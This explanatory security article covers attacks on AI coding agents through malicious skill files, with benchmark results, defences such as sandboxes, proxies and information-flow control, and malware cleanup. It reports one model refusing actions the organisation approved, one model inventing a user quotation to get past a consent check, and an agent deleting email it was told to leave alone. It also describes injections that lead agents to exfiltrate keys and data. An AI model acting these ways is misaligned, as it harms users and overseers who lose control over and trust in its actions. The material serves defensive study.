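An agent that ignored every instruction in every skill would have an attack success rate of zero, but skills would be useless to it. The approving policy in *SKILL-INJECT* reveals such agents, because they ignore instructions even when the policy allows them. Subtracting the "forbidden" column from the "approved" column roughly measures how well a model distinguishes the two situations. A perfect agent would score 100 points, and one that ignored the policy would score about zero.

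No model came close to 100. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini scored highest, with 29.5 points, but it also carried out 45.3% of the forbidden actions. Opus 4.5 scored −5.8 because it carried out only 1.4% of the actions that the policy approved. Its low attack success rate therefore came largely from rejecting such instructions whether or not the organisation had authorised them.

The wording of the test may have contributed. The policies appeared under an all-caps heading that called them a security protocol from the system administrator, and they ended with an order to comply. Schmotz and colleagues tried several other headings, but none reliably made Opus 4.5 follow the approving policy more often.

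Weak models can also look safe. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rates of forbidden actions among the models in the table, but it completed only 64.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5. The team also tested the much older GPT-4, which carried out the fewest attacks and completed the fewest tasks. Many of the skill files were too long for its context, so it missed both the useful instructions and the malicious ones.

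Newer models show the same trade-off. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that, in cybersecurity-related coding tests, the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. Those tests involve malicious users rather than malicious skills, but anyone comparing agents should still ask for both refusal rates, since people may turn off a safeguard that keeps blocking their work.

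### Obvious harm and repeated attempts

Agents carried out many of the obviously harmful instructions, which no policy could justify, such as deleting the user's files and sending phishing emails to all her contacts. The first column of figures below shows how often each model did so in a single run. The last column shows the share of instructions that worked at least once when the researchers placed them at five different positions in the same skill file. The middle column shows the share expected if the five attempts were independent.

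| Model | One run | Five attempts, if independent | Five positions, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 36% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 58% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 64% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 94% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 94% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 96% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 99% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | over 99% | 75.0% |

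The middle column treats attempts as independent. For Opus 4.5, an attack that succeeds 15.9% of the time fails 84.1% of the time. The chance that five attempts all fail is therefore 0.841⁵, or about 0.42, which leaves about a 58% chance that at least one succeeds. The observed figure was 19.4%, or 7 of 36 instructions.

The gap suggests that failures are correlated. If every instruction had the same 15.9% chance of working on each attempt, 58% would work at least once in five attempts. If 15.9% of instructions always worked and the rest never did, the figure after five attempts would still be 15.9%. The result for Opus 4.5 is much closer to the second case. The model seems to follow certain malicious instructions and not others, almost regardless of where they appear.

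This comparison is approximate because the single-run rate comes from 82 cases, the five-position rate comes from a different set of 36, and different language models judged the two sets. The smaller set may have been easier to resist. But the observed rate is well below the rate expected under independence for all eight models, so correlation is probably part of the explanation.

Changing only the user's task made no statistically significant difference. When the skill, position and task all varied across several attempts, the share of instructions that worked at least once ranged from 16.7% for Opus 4.5 to 83.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. An attacker who can publish many variations therefore has a better chance of success than a single-run rate suggests, though a smaller one than if the attempts were independent.

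Repeated attempts help an attacker more when the attacks are strong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which one attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% of the time and a hundred attempts 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so the first ten were almost independent and the correlation became obvious only later. A tester with a limited number of runs therefore learns more from trying many different attacks than from repeating a few.

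### Scripts, descriptions and screening

Schmotz and colleagues also compared instructions written in SKILL.md with attacks hidden in a bundled script. Context-dependent attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time from a script and 53.8% from SKILL.md. Obviously harmful attacks succeeded 62.8% and 53.7% of the time, respectively. A test that only puts instructions in SKILL.md will therefore probably make an agent look safer than it is.

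Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker added a sentence to the skill's description. On average across three models, the success rate rose from 46.8% to 64.5% with no policy, and from 26.1% to 43.7% when a policy forbade the action. The added sentence offset most of the policy's reduction of about 21 points.

Finally, the team asked seven language models to read each skill and answer whether they would recommend it. They recommended between 88.2% and 98.5% of the clean skills. After the researchers added an injection, Opus 4.5 still recommended 4.4% of the skills and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini 35.3%. Models seem to detect a malicious instruction more easily when reviewing a skill than in the middle of a task, since Opus 4.5 carried out 15.9% of the obviously harmful instructions.

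However, the screening models had trouble accounting for authorisation. When a policy approved the added action, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 recommended none of the skills, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini recommended 67.6%. An organisation could use a cautious model to flag skills for human review, but if that model makes the final decision, it will block some skills the organisation has approved.

### Newer tests of skill files

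The models in *SKILL-INJECT* are now several generations old. Later benchmarks use some newer ones and also examine why attacks fail.

*SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 879 attacks built on 71 skills against eight combinations of a model and an agent program, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A fixed program, rather than a language model, checked whether the harm occurred. In the most vulnerable combination, 86.3% of the ordinary attacks succeeded. Many attacks failed because the agent never opened or ran the poisoned file. When it did, the success rate was much higher.

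The attack success rate is therefore the product of two numbers:

attack success rate = share of runs that reach the poisoned file × success rate in those runs

Suppose an agent reads the file containing a malicious instruction in half of the runs and obeys the instruction in 80% of those. The attack success rate is 40%, but an attacker who moved the instruction to a file the agent always reads might get close to 80%. Testers who record only the 40% would overestimate the agent's resistance.

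*SkillHarm* also includes 192 attacks that take two sessions. In the first, the agent does its job without causing harm, but a script quietly rewrites other files in the skill. The harm comes when the agent uses the altered skill for a later task. Up to 69.3% of these attacks succeeded. Ning and colleagues found that none of seven earlier skill benchmarks covered attacks across sessions. *SKILL-INJECT*, for example, shuts down its container after one task, so it would record the first session as safe.

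The attacks in *SkillHarm* were stronger than a careless attacker's would be. Claude Opus 4.7 designed them and revised any that looked suspicious. For the single-session attacks, *SkillHarm* also used files that agents had reached in at least 30% of ordinary runs. Adding a warning to the system prompt did not reliably lower the attacks' overall success rate.

*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) reports even higher numbers but measures something different. The researchers took 471 real attack commands from a library that security teams use for testing. Six language models each wrote an innocent-sounding description for every command, which produced 2,826 skills. Each skill presented its command as a "mandatory preflight" check to run before starting work. The researchers gave the skills to Gemini CLI and to Qwen Code,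 Alibaba's programming agent, set both to approve every action automatically, and asked for a simple web app.

Gemini CLI went along with the attack in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs, and Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%. The lower figure in each range comes from a majority vote of three language-model judges, and the higher one corrects for a mistake the judges tended to make. The results hardly depended on which model had written the description.

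"Went along" means that the agent said it would run the command or confirmed that it had. The researchers found independent evidence of execution in only one of 5,629 runs. They attribute this to their test setup, which stopped each run after two minutes and restricted what the agent could change. They treat their rates as a lower bound on the risk, since a more elaborate disguise might work better. But the rates could also overstate how many attacks were completed, because an agent that says it will run a command may not run it.

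This probably explains part of the difference from *SKILL-INJECT*, where the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, carried out 62.2% of obviously harmful instructions in the same agent program. Yang and colleagues also told the agents to look at the available skills before starting, which made them more likely to find the malicious step.

The study's most useful findings concern the runs where the attack failed. Agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 112 of the 5,629 runs (1.99%). Of the 732 Qwen Code runs where the attack failed, the agent never mentioned the malicious step in 377 and mentioned it without committing to it in 186. It recognised a threat in 95 and skipped the step as irrelevant to building a web app in the other 74.

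Judging relevance may be a useful defence because it doesn't require the agent to recognise an attack. It could also help explain why Qwen Code agreed to 38.5% of the commands that sent data out of the system, while Gemini CLI agreed to 95.5%.

The three judges often disagreed about Qwen Code. One judge alone would have put its rate at 94.8%, and another at 22.4%. One of the researchers then labelled a sample of the disputed runs without seeing the judges' votes, which gave an estimate of 70.9%. Any organisation that uses a language model to score its tests should check some of the results by hand, especially the ambiguous ones.

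### What the system cards measure

AI companies publish system cards with new models to describe their capabilities and safety test results. Anthropic's recent cards show rapid progress against prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios with Opus 5, released in July 2026. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

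If no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 2.3%. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb, which divides 3 by the number of tests to get the highest rate still reasonably compatible with no successes. It assumes the scenarios are a fair sample of the attacks the agent will face, but real attackers choose whichever attack works best.

Coding agents have improved as well. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, quotes an attack success rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 from the model's system card, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker adjusted after each failure, with 200 attempts per scenario.

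A review of the next version's system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), says that resistance to indirect prompt injection improved again. But it says a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1 is that it accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify, which malicious skills could exploit. Anthropic has since replaced both models with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026.

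None of these results is reported as coming from a test of malicious skill files. The browser scenarios use web pages, and tests of indirect prompt injection usually use web pages, emails and similar material. Learning to ignore instructions in such material doesn't help a model with skills.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) provides direct evidence that resistance to web attacks doesn't carry over to malicious skills. Handwritten attacks on web pages failed in all 140 attempts. The researchers then gave a programming agent malicious skills and a routine request to commit and push recent changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the harmful action in 40 of 120 runs (33.3%) and GPT-5.4 in 227 of 340 (66.8%).

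The skill figures combine results from only three of the study's 54 attack methods for Sonnet 4.6 and six for GPT-5.4, and the agent worked with simulated command output. The figures show that well-chosen malicious skills can defeat a model that resists web attacks, but not how often an average malicious skill would succeed. Both models are older than Opus 5, whose improved resistance to web attacks may or may not extend to skills.

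For OpenAI's and Google's models, most of the evidence about skills comes from outside researchers. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 doesn't show how attack success rates rise as an attacker keeps trying. Promptfoo's independent test of that model found that the success rate of jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its own rules, rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns of conversation. Jailbreaks are a different attack from malicious skills, but the increase shows that a success rate from a single attempt may reveal little. The Decoder reports attack success rates as high as 92% in Gray Swan's test for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, both since replaced.

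### A small test plan

Published rates describe particular models and settings, so an organisation can learn more from testing the agent its staff use, with its own policies and permissions. About 75 runs are enough for a first look, and a security employee could prepare them without writing real malware.

1. **Choose the skills and tasks.** Pick five skills that staff use and three ordinary tasks for each. Run the 15 tasks once with the clean skills, to see how often the agent succeeds without an attack.
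2. **Write 30 different instructions.** Half should be clearly harmful, such as sending a password file to a stranger. The other half should depend on policy, such as copying a report to an outside server. Put some in the body of SKILL.md, some in bundled scripts and some in descriptions.
3. **Make the harm fake.** Use a disposable machine with invented files and passwords, and block its access to everything except a test server that records what it receives. An instruction to delete files should point to a folder of dummy documents.
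4. **Vary the policy.** Run each policy-dependent instruction three times, with a policy that approves the action, one that forbids it and none at all. Write the policy in the organisation's normal style and put it where the agent would normally find it. With one run for each clearly harmful instruction, this makes 60 runs.
5. **Record actions from outside the agent.** Log commands, file changes and network connections, and note whether the agent reached the poisoned file.
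6. **Test a second session.** For a few of the skills, keep the installation and give the agent another task. Compare the skill's files with the originals before and after, since an unexpected change is a warning even if nothing else happened.

The log should also record who gave each approval. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 once made up a quotation from the user to get past a check that required the user's consent to a deletion. Testers who relied on the agent's own account would have recorded a valid approval. No attacker was involved, and such workarounds appeared in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

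The results should include at least four numbers: how many prohibited or clearly harmful actions the agent carried out, how many approved actions it carried out, how many of the users' tasks it completed, and how many runs reached the attack. Suppose the agent carried out none of the 30 prohibited actions and 12 of the 15 approved ones, and reached the poisoned file in every run. That would be a good result, but by the same rule of thumb the true failure rate could be as high as 10%. If the agent had reached the file in only 15 of the 30 prohibited runs, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 20%.

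A malicious instruction that worked even once will probably work again, so the testers should find out which permission made the harm possible and remove it if staff don't need it. They should repeat the whole test when the organisation changes the model, the agent program or its approval settings. Writing some new instructions each time also helps, since a model may have learned to recognise the old ones.

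## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Even an agent that does well in tests will sometimes obey a malicious instruction. The harm it can then do depends on what the operating system, the network and the user's other accounts allow. Controls there work whether or not the model recognises the attack.

Suppose a user asks her agent to correct a slide in a client's presentation. The skill she installed has a "backup" step like the one in *SKILL-INJECT*, but it takes more data. After each edit, the agent runs a script that uploads the presentation, the rest of her documents and her saved keys to the attacker's server. The script also creates a scheduled job that repeats the upload every night. If the computer doesn't restrict what the agent can do, all of this works, and the agent reports that it has corrected the slide and made a backup.

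### A separate account or machine

If the agent runs under its own user account, the operating system can stop a malicious script it runs from opening the user's private files, including documents and keys. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and disk, is a stronger barrier because a program that takes it over completely still has to break out to reach the real computer. *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a guide from the security non-profit OWASP, cites a February 2026 Microsoft advisory that warned against running OpenClaw on an ordinary home or work computer.

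Using a virtual machine is less convenient, because the user has to set up her tools again and copy files in and out. Sharing her whole home folder with it would save that effort but remove most of the protection. Even without that sharing, the script can still steal the presentation, which she had to copy in, and any keys she stored in the virtual machine. The nightly job also still runs, but only inside the virtual machine.

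### Limits on reading and writing

Limiting which files an agent can read reduces what a script can steal, and limiting where the agent can write reduces what the script can damage or leave behind. If the agent can read and write only in one project folder, the script can't reach keys stored elsewhere or create its nightly job, which requires a change outside the folder.

The operating system or a sandbox has to enforce these limits. A restriction built into the agent's own file-reading tool wouldn't stop a Python script, which opens files directly. Write protection should also cover the files that an agent loads in later sessions. OWASP recommends extra review for any skill that requests write access to the agent's identity, memory or AGENTS.md files.

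Some legitimate tasks will fail until the user grants access to another folder. The presentation is still exposed because the agent needs it for the task.

### A list of permitted destinations

The user can send all of the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that allows connections only to listed addresses. The attacker's server isn't on the list, so the upload fails. A restriction like this stopped the original backup attack on Claude's web version. OWASP recommends listing specific domains for each skill instead of using a single setting that turns the network on or off.

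These lists need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring.

A list also can't stop theft through a service it permits. If the user's own cloud storage is on the list, the script could upload the presentation to the attacker's account with the same company. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) measured this weakness by running malicious skills on OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes. A fixed list let through 75% of the malicious transmissions the agents attempted. That list deliberately included stand-ins for the destinations the attacks used most often, so an ordinary list would probably stop more.

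### Credentials outside the agent's reach

An agent can use a service without holding the key to it. A separate program, often called a broker, can keep the key, check each request and add the key before forwarding the request. Alternatively, the broker can give the agent a token that expires after a few minutes and permits only one kind of action. Either way, a malicious script that the agent runs can't steal a lasting key from it.

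OWASP recommends separate credentials for each skill, because a shared set gives every skill the access of the most powerful one. Narrow credentials also limit the damage when an agent makes a mistake without being attacked. OWASP describes how Summer Yue, who works at Meta AI, asked OpenClaw to review her inbox without taking any action, but it deleted large amounts of email before the process was stopped. A read-only token would have prevented the deletions.

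A broker takes work to set up, and some services don't offer narrow tokens. A broker also doesn't prevent misuse during the task. If the agent is allowed to upload files to the user's cloud storage and share them, the script can have the broker do both.

### Permissions for each skill

The controls described so far apply to the whole agent, so a weather skill gets the same access as an email skill. Li and colleagues point out that skills don't have to declare what access they need, so neither users nor auditing tools can tell whether a sandbox is adequate.

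*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added such a statement, in a file that lists each skill's permissions, such as reading files or posting to the web. A hook checks every tool call against the list. If the call is a typed command, a small read-only agent first examines the command and any script it runs to work out which permissions they need. In a test with a Word-document skill, the agent found that a backup script posted to the web. The skill had no permission for that, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

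Across 50 skills and three agents, SkillGuard reduced the success rate of context-dependent attacks from 35.3% to 20.7% and of obvious attacks from 36.7% to 18.0%. The share of users' tasks completed also fell, from 87.1% to 80.6%. Codex accounted for the whole decline, with its completion rate dropping from 97.6% to 78.0%.

The researchers wrote the permission lists themselves from clean versions of the skills. An attacker could declare web access "for backups" in a malicious skill's list, so someone else has to write or review it. On the other hand, the test automatically approved every declared permission, and a real user might have refused some.

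Many of the remaining attacks used permissions that the skill needed anyway. One had an email skill forward the entire inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Another had a document skill replace politically sensitive words, which requires only the ability to edit documents.

A control has to consider the user's current request to catch such cases. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats an action as excessive if the request doesn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. It tests the second condition by removing the action and running the task again. One skill it found was supposed to chart the user's working hours, but it also sent the report to a stranger on Telegram and collected the user's command history.

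SkillScope found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, nearly one in ten. Many of these actions may come from careless design, so the figure isn't a count of malicious skills. The program then rewrote skills so that such actions ran only when the task required them. This cut the number of excessive actions by 88.56%, and every legitimate task in the test still succeeded.

### Why approval prompts weaken

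The remaining control is to ask the user for approval before a risky action. In the backup example, she could refuse the upload if she understood the request. But nearly every request she sees is for a harmless action, so reading carefully rarely changes the outcome, and she learns to approve.

In the largest experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

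Anthropic used the study to promote an automated alternative. The testers also worked in an environment made for the study, so they had less to lose than on their own computers. But data from ordinary use are consistent with its findings. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, yet reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. People seem to pay more attention to a plan, which explains what the agent intends to do, than to a single command.

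Smaller studies support this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had given too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

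"Always Allow" can also cover far more than the user intends. Anthropic reports that 43% of active command-line users have a rule approving every command for an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. In the original backup experiment, a rule like this let the script run without a permission prompt.

One remedy is to ask the user for approval less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Claude Code shows 84% fewer approval prompts when it automatically approves commands inside a sandbox. This is safe only if the sandbox has the right limits.

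The remaining prompts also have to cover the actions that matter. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated agents whose users became more likely to approve with each prompt. When the software asked only about payment amounts and new recipients, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions. Most of those attacks (25% of all sessions) succeeded through actions that needed no approval. For example, splitting a large payment into small ones always worked until the researchers limited the total. The simulation used an assumed rate at which users tire, so the percentages illustrate the problem and don't predict real losses.

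A useful approval prompt describes the effect of an action. A user who sees "Send the client's presentation to an address you have never used?" has a good reason to refuse, but she would have little to judge by if she saw only "Run backup.py?"

### Fixing the plan in advance

Some designs limit the influence of untrusted text instead of asking the user about each action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several. In one, called plan-then-execute, the model turns the user's request into a fixed list of steps before it reads any outside material. If a user asks the agent to email today's schedule to her boss, the steps are to read the calendar and send an email to her boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

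The dual-LLM pattern splits the work between a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables and passes their contents to tools without showing them to the privileged model.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, extends this approach. The privileged model writes a short program for the task, and the software runs it while tracking where each piece of data came from. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses why the tracking matters. In a two-model system without tracking, an injection can make the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply that the plan then sends. Tracking lets the software block that reply.

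The program can still leak information indirectly, through its choices. Suppose it sends one of two harmless messages depending on whether the notes mention a merger. Neither message contains any of the notes, but an attacker who sees which one arrives learns the answer. To prevent this, the software also has to track which data influenced those choices.

Information-flow control applies the same idea to an agent that decides its steps as it goes. FIDES, a Microsoft system described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, gives every piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other as public or secret. Combined data take the stricter label in each case:

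- trusted + untrusted = untrusted
- public + secret = secret

When the model reads an email from a stranger, its whole context becomes untrusted. A policy can then block any email to an outside address, whatever the model outputs. This kind of restriction would soon prevent an agent that reads a lot of untrusted text from doing anything important, so FIDES keeps such text in containers until the model needs it. A quarantined model can then extract an answer in a restricted form, such as a date.

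With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of prompt injection. FIDES completed 8% more tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, than a basic agent under policy enforcement. With the policies off, its extra mechanisms reduced task completion by 6.3% compared with a basic agent.

### Why skills don't fit these designs

These designs need a trusted source for the plan. FIDES, for example, assumes that system messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy, but a skill's description is part of the system prompt, and a stranger may have written it.

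Schmotz and colleagues object more generally that these designs rely on the user's request to determine the agent's actions, while a skill exists to supply actions the request doesn't mention. If the planning model is allowed to read the presentation skill, the backup step can become part of the plan, and the software will protect that step from interference. Without access to the skill, the agent can't learn how to edit the presentation. They recommend treating skills as untrusted, giving each one the least access it needs, and using context to decide whether to authorise actions that affect outside systems.

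### Enforcing rules while a skill runs

Several systems from 2026 let the skill influence the plan but restrict its effects. In *RuntimeTickets*, a language model reads the task and the skill before work starts and proposes a "ticket", which can narrow what the user's software already allows but never widen it. From then on, no language model is involved in the decisions. A proxy checks every outgoing transmission against three conditions:

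- It goes to the recipient named in the task.
- It contains the kind of file that the task should produce.
- It keeps the total sent within the task's limit.

The backup fails the first condition. The other two conditions still apply if the attacker can read what reaches the task's own recipient. In the test, no malicious transmission got through and the proxy blocked no honest skill. Honest runs delivered their result 68.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% without the proxy, so most failures had causes other than the proxy.

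This is the strongest result for skills so far, but it addresses a narrow problem. The system needs the recipient, file type and amount in advance, which suits a weekly report better than an open-ended request. It also has to read what the agent sends. The harmless tasks in the tests used unencrypted uploads, but most real services encrypt theirs, so a company would need a way to inspect encrypted traffic. The main test covered only outgoing data, so it would not detect a biased answer that stayed on the computer.

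*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole sequence of an agent's actions. For example, a rule might forbid uploading a client's file unless the user has named the recipient. Reading the file, compressing it and uploading the archive could each look acceptable, but together they break the rule. On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. But it can't monitor what happens inside a script, so it could miss a backup script that does all three steps in one command.

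Another approach makes the skill more like a fixed program. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) describes a system called SIGIL that converts a skill's written instructions into an executable procedure with defined inputs. A reviewer could look for the backup step in that procedure before anyone used the skill.

Combinations of skills need their own checks. *CoSA* (2026) shows that one skill can reuse another's files or ratings without the restrictions that originally applied to them. A guard in the agent software substantially reduced such violations in a recruiting test with OpenClaw.

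### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP published version 0.5 of its *Agentic Skills Top 10* in June 2026. The project is still at the incubator stage, so the list may change. The last column summarizes the list's main recommendations.

| Risk | Severity | What it means | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | Critical | An author hides harmful code or instructions | Signatures and marketplace scans |
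| Supply chain compromise | Critical | An attacker takes over an account, component or registry | Provenance and public logs |
| Over-privileged skills | High | A skill has more access than its job needs | Minimal declared permissions |
| Insecure metadata | High | A name, description or permission list is false | Automated checks of listings |
| Unsafe deserialization | High | A settings file runs code while the agent loads it | Safe file readers in a sandbox |
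| Weak isolation | High | Skills run with the agent's full access | Containers and sandboxes |
| Update drift | Medium | Installed versions miss fixes or change unnoticed | Pinning and hash checks |
| Poor scanning | Medium | Scanners miss harmful wording | Checks of behaviour and meaning |
| No governance | Medium | Nobody tracks which skills are in use | Inventories and audits |
| Cross-platform reuse | Medium | A skill moves to an agent with different protections | A shared format and a new check |

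OWASP says no single control is enough. It gives the example of an over-privileged skill that should only look up records in a database but holds an administrator's password. A prompt injection could make the agent use that skill to delete the records. With a read-only login, the agent couldn't delete them even if it obeyed the injection.

### What agent makers provide by default

Defaults matter because many people never change them. OpenClaw still runs commands on the owner's computer unless she turns on its sandbox. Codex, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code can approve commands automatically inside a sandbox.

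Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode. A classifier, a model trained to sort actions into categories, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. Auto mode also sets aside broad rules such as "always allow Python".

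In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it missed. Requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve every command would therefore have blocked 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic also commissioned a test with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode. Without auto mode, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same Claude models, so most of their resistance came from the models themselves. Anthropic reports no test with malicious skills, and a classifier could mistake a skill's backup step for part of the user's task. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends using the feature in an isolated environment.

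### Advice for a home user

The most valuable step is to keep the agent away from things it doesn't need. An assistant like OpenClaw should run in a virtual machine, on a spare computer or at least under a separate account, with its sandbox on. The user can give it copies of the files it needs for each task and keep the originals, along with backups of anything important, where it can't reach them.

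The agent should have its own accounts where possible. A new email address is safer than access to years of messages, and a prepaid card with a low balance is safer than a main bank card. Wallet recovery phrases and the password manager should stay off the machine the agent runs on.

She should keep approval prompts for sending, spending, deleting and contacting new addresses. Routine actions inside the sandbox can go ahead without one. If a prompt offers "always allow" for Python or all commands, she should approve only the current request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents look for alternatives after a refusal, which is unwelcome when the user didn't want the action at all. When her agent proposes an alternative, she should ask herself whether she objected to the method or to the action itself.

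### Advice for an organisation

An organisation can enforce limits that employees can't easily switch off. It should route agents' traffic through a central proxy, keep credentials in a broker, and lock approval settings through its management software. It should start with agents that can both read customer data and contact outside services, because one malicious instruction can make them send that data out.

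Each approved skill needs a permission list written or checked by someone other than its author. The list should name destinations as well as types of access. For repeated tasks such as paying invoices, the organisation can also fix the recipient, the type of file and the total amount for each run. Employees should review plans and unusual effects, because if they were asked to approve every command, they would mostly do so out of habit.

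Finally, the organisation should test these controls without relying on the model to refuse. A security employee can run a harmless script, with the agent's permissions, that tries to read a decoy file, find a fake key and send both to a test server. The employee should then try to send them through a service the proxy permits, since a list of allowed destinations won't block that route by itself.

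## Removing a malicious package and its traces

Uninstalling a malicious package deletes the package's own folder, but not the changes it made elsewhere on the computer. The user also needs to replace her passwords and keys, but one worm that spread in 2026 could delete her files if she did this too early.

### What uninstalling leaves behind

The devinism skill added reminders to AGENTS.md and to SOUL.md, which describes the OpenClaw assistant's personality. OpenClaw loads both files in every session, whichever skills the user has installed. VirusTotal warned in February 2026 that deleting the skill's folder may leave those lines in place. Devinism's author called it benign, but an attacker could use the same method to add a line telling the agent to run commands without asking. An antivirus program may miss that line because it is only a sentence in a text file.

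The wake-up skill used a third file, HEARTBEAT.md, to keep agents in contact with its server. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* similarly warns about MEMORY.md, where an agent keeps notes for later sessions. Other changes don't involve the agent. The remote command prompt that better-polymarket opened could keep running after the agent exited, and evilweather's login key would work without the skill.

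Mini Shai-Hulud, the worm behind the signed malicious packages of May 2026, left code in several places. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, found that it added a hook to a project's Claude Code settings that ran a malicious script from the VS Code settings folder at the start of every session. It also added a task to the VS Code settings that ran a copy of the script from the Claude Code settings folder when someone opened the project folder. Deleting only the copy in the Claude Code settings folder would therefore leave the hook working.

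Both settings files belong to the project, so removing the npm package leaves them in place. According to Hive Security, VS Code runs such tasks only if the user has trusted the folder and their settings allow it.

The worm also spread these hooks to other projects. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes how the worm searched the disk for other Claude Code and VS Code settings. *Your Agents Answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) reports that a June version used a stolen GitHub token to add hooks to every repository the victim could change. A victim who cleaned her laptop could reinfect it by downloading her project again, and a colleague who opened the project to investigate could also cause an infection.

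Some related malware used Python instead. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* describes variants from March and June that added a file that runs whenever any Python program starts. Reinstalling the infected package doesn't remove that file.

Copies can also survive on the internet. Hive Pro reports that researchers detected the May attack about 20 minutes after the first malicious release, but people could still install the packages for hours because npm restricts withdrawing packages that others depend on. Skills are even easier to copy, and most of the repositories that still held the fake "improved" skills in late November were copies of other repositories. Because one skill folder can work in several agents, the user should search every agent's skill folder and any saved copies and backups.

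### The token trap

Revoking a token makes the service stop accepting it. Security teams usually do this immediately, because a thief can use a stolen token from anywhere. Marinho (2026) writes in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* that immediate revocation was the right first step in almost every similar incident he had worked on.

Mini Shai-Hulud made revoking a stolen token dangerous by installing a small monitoring program that started with the computer. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) explains that the program used the token to contact GitHub every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejected the token, the program deleted the user's home directory, which normally holds documents and settings. Infinum's account of its own response, *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, says that revoking the token first would have wiped a developer's home directory.

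Later versions were less predictable. In August, attackers compromised keyv and cacheable, two widely used npm packages. Their monitor ran whatever commands the attackers had supplied, so a victim couldn't know what revoking the token would do. It also deleted itself after 24 hours, so its absence doesn't prove a computer is clean. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) describes a similar monitor for Windows in October.

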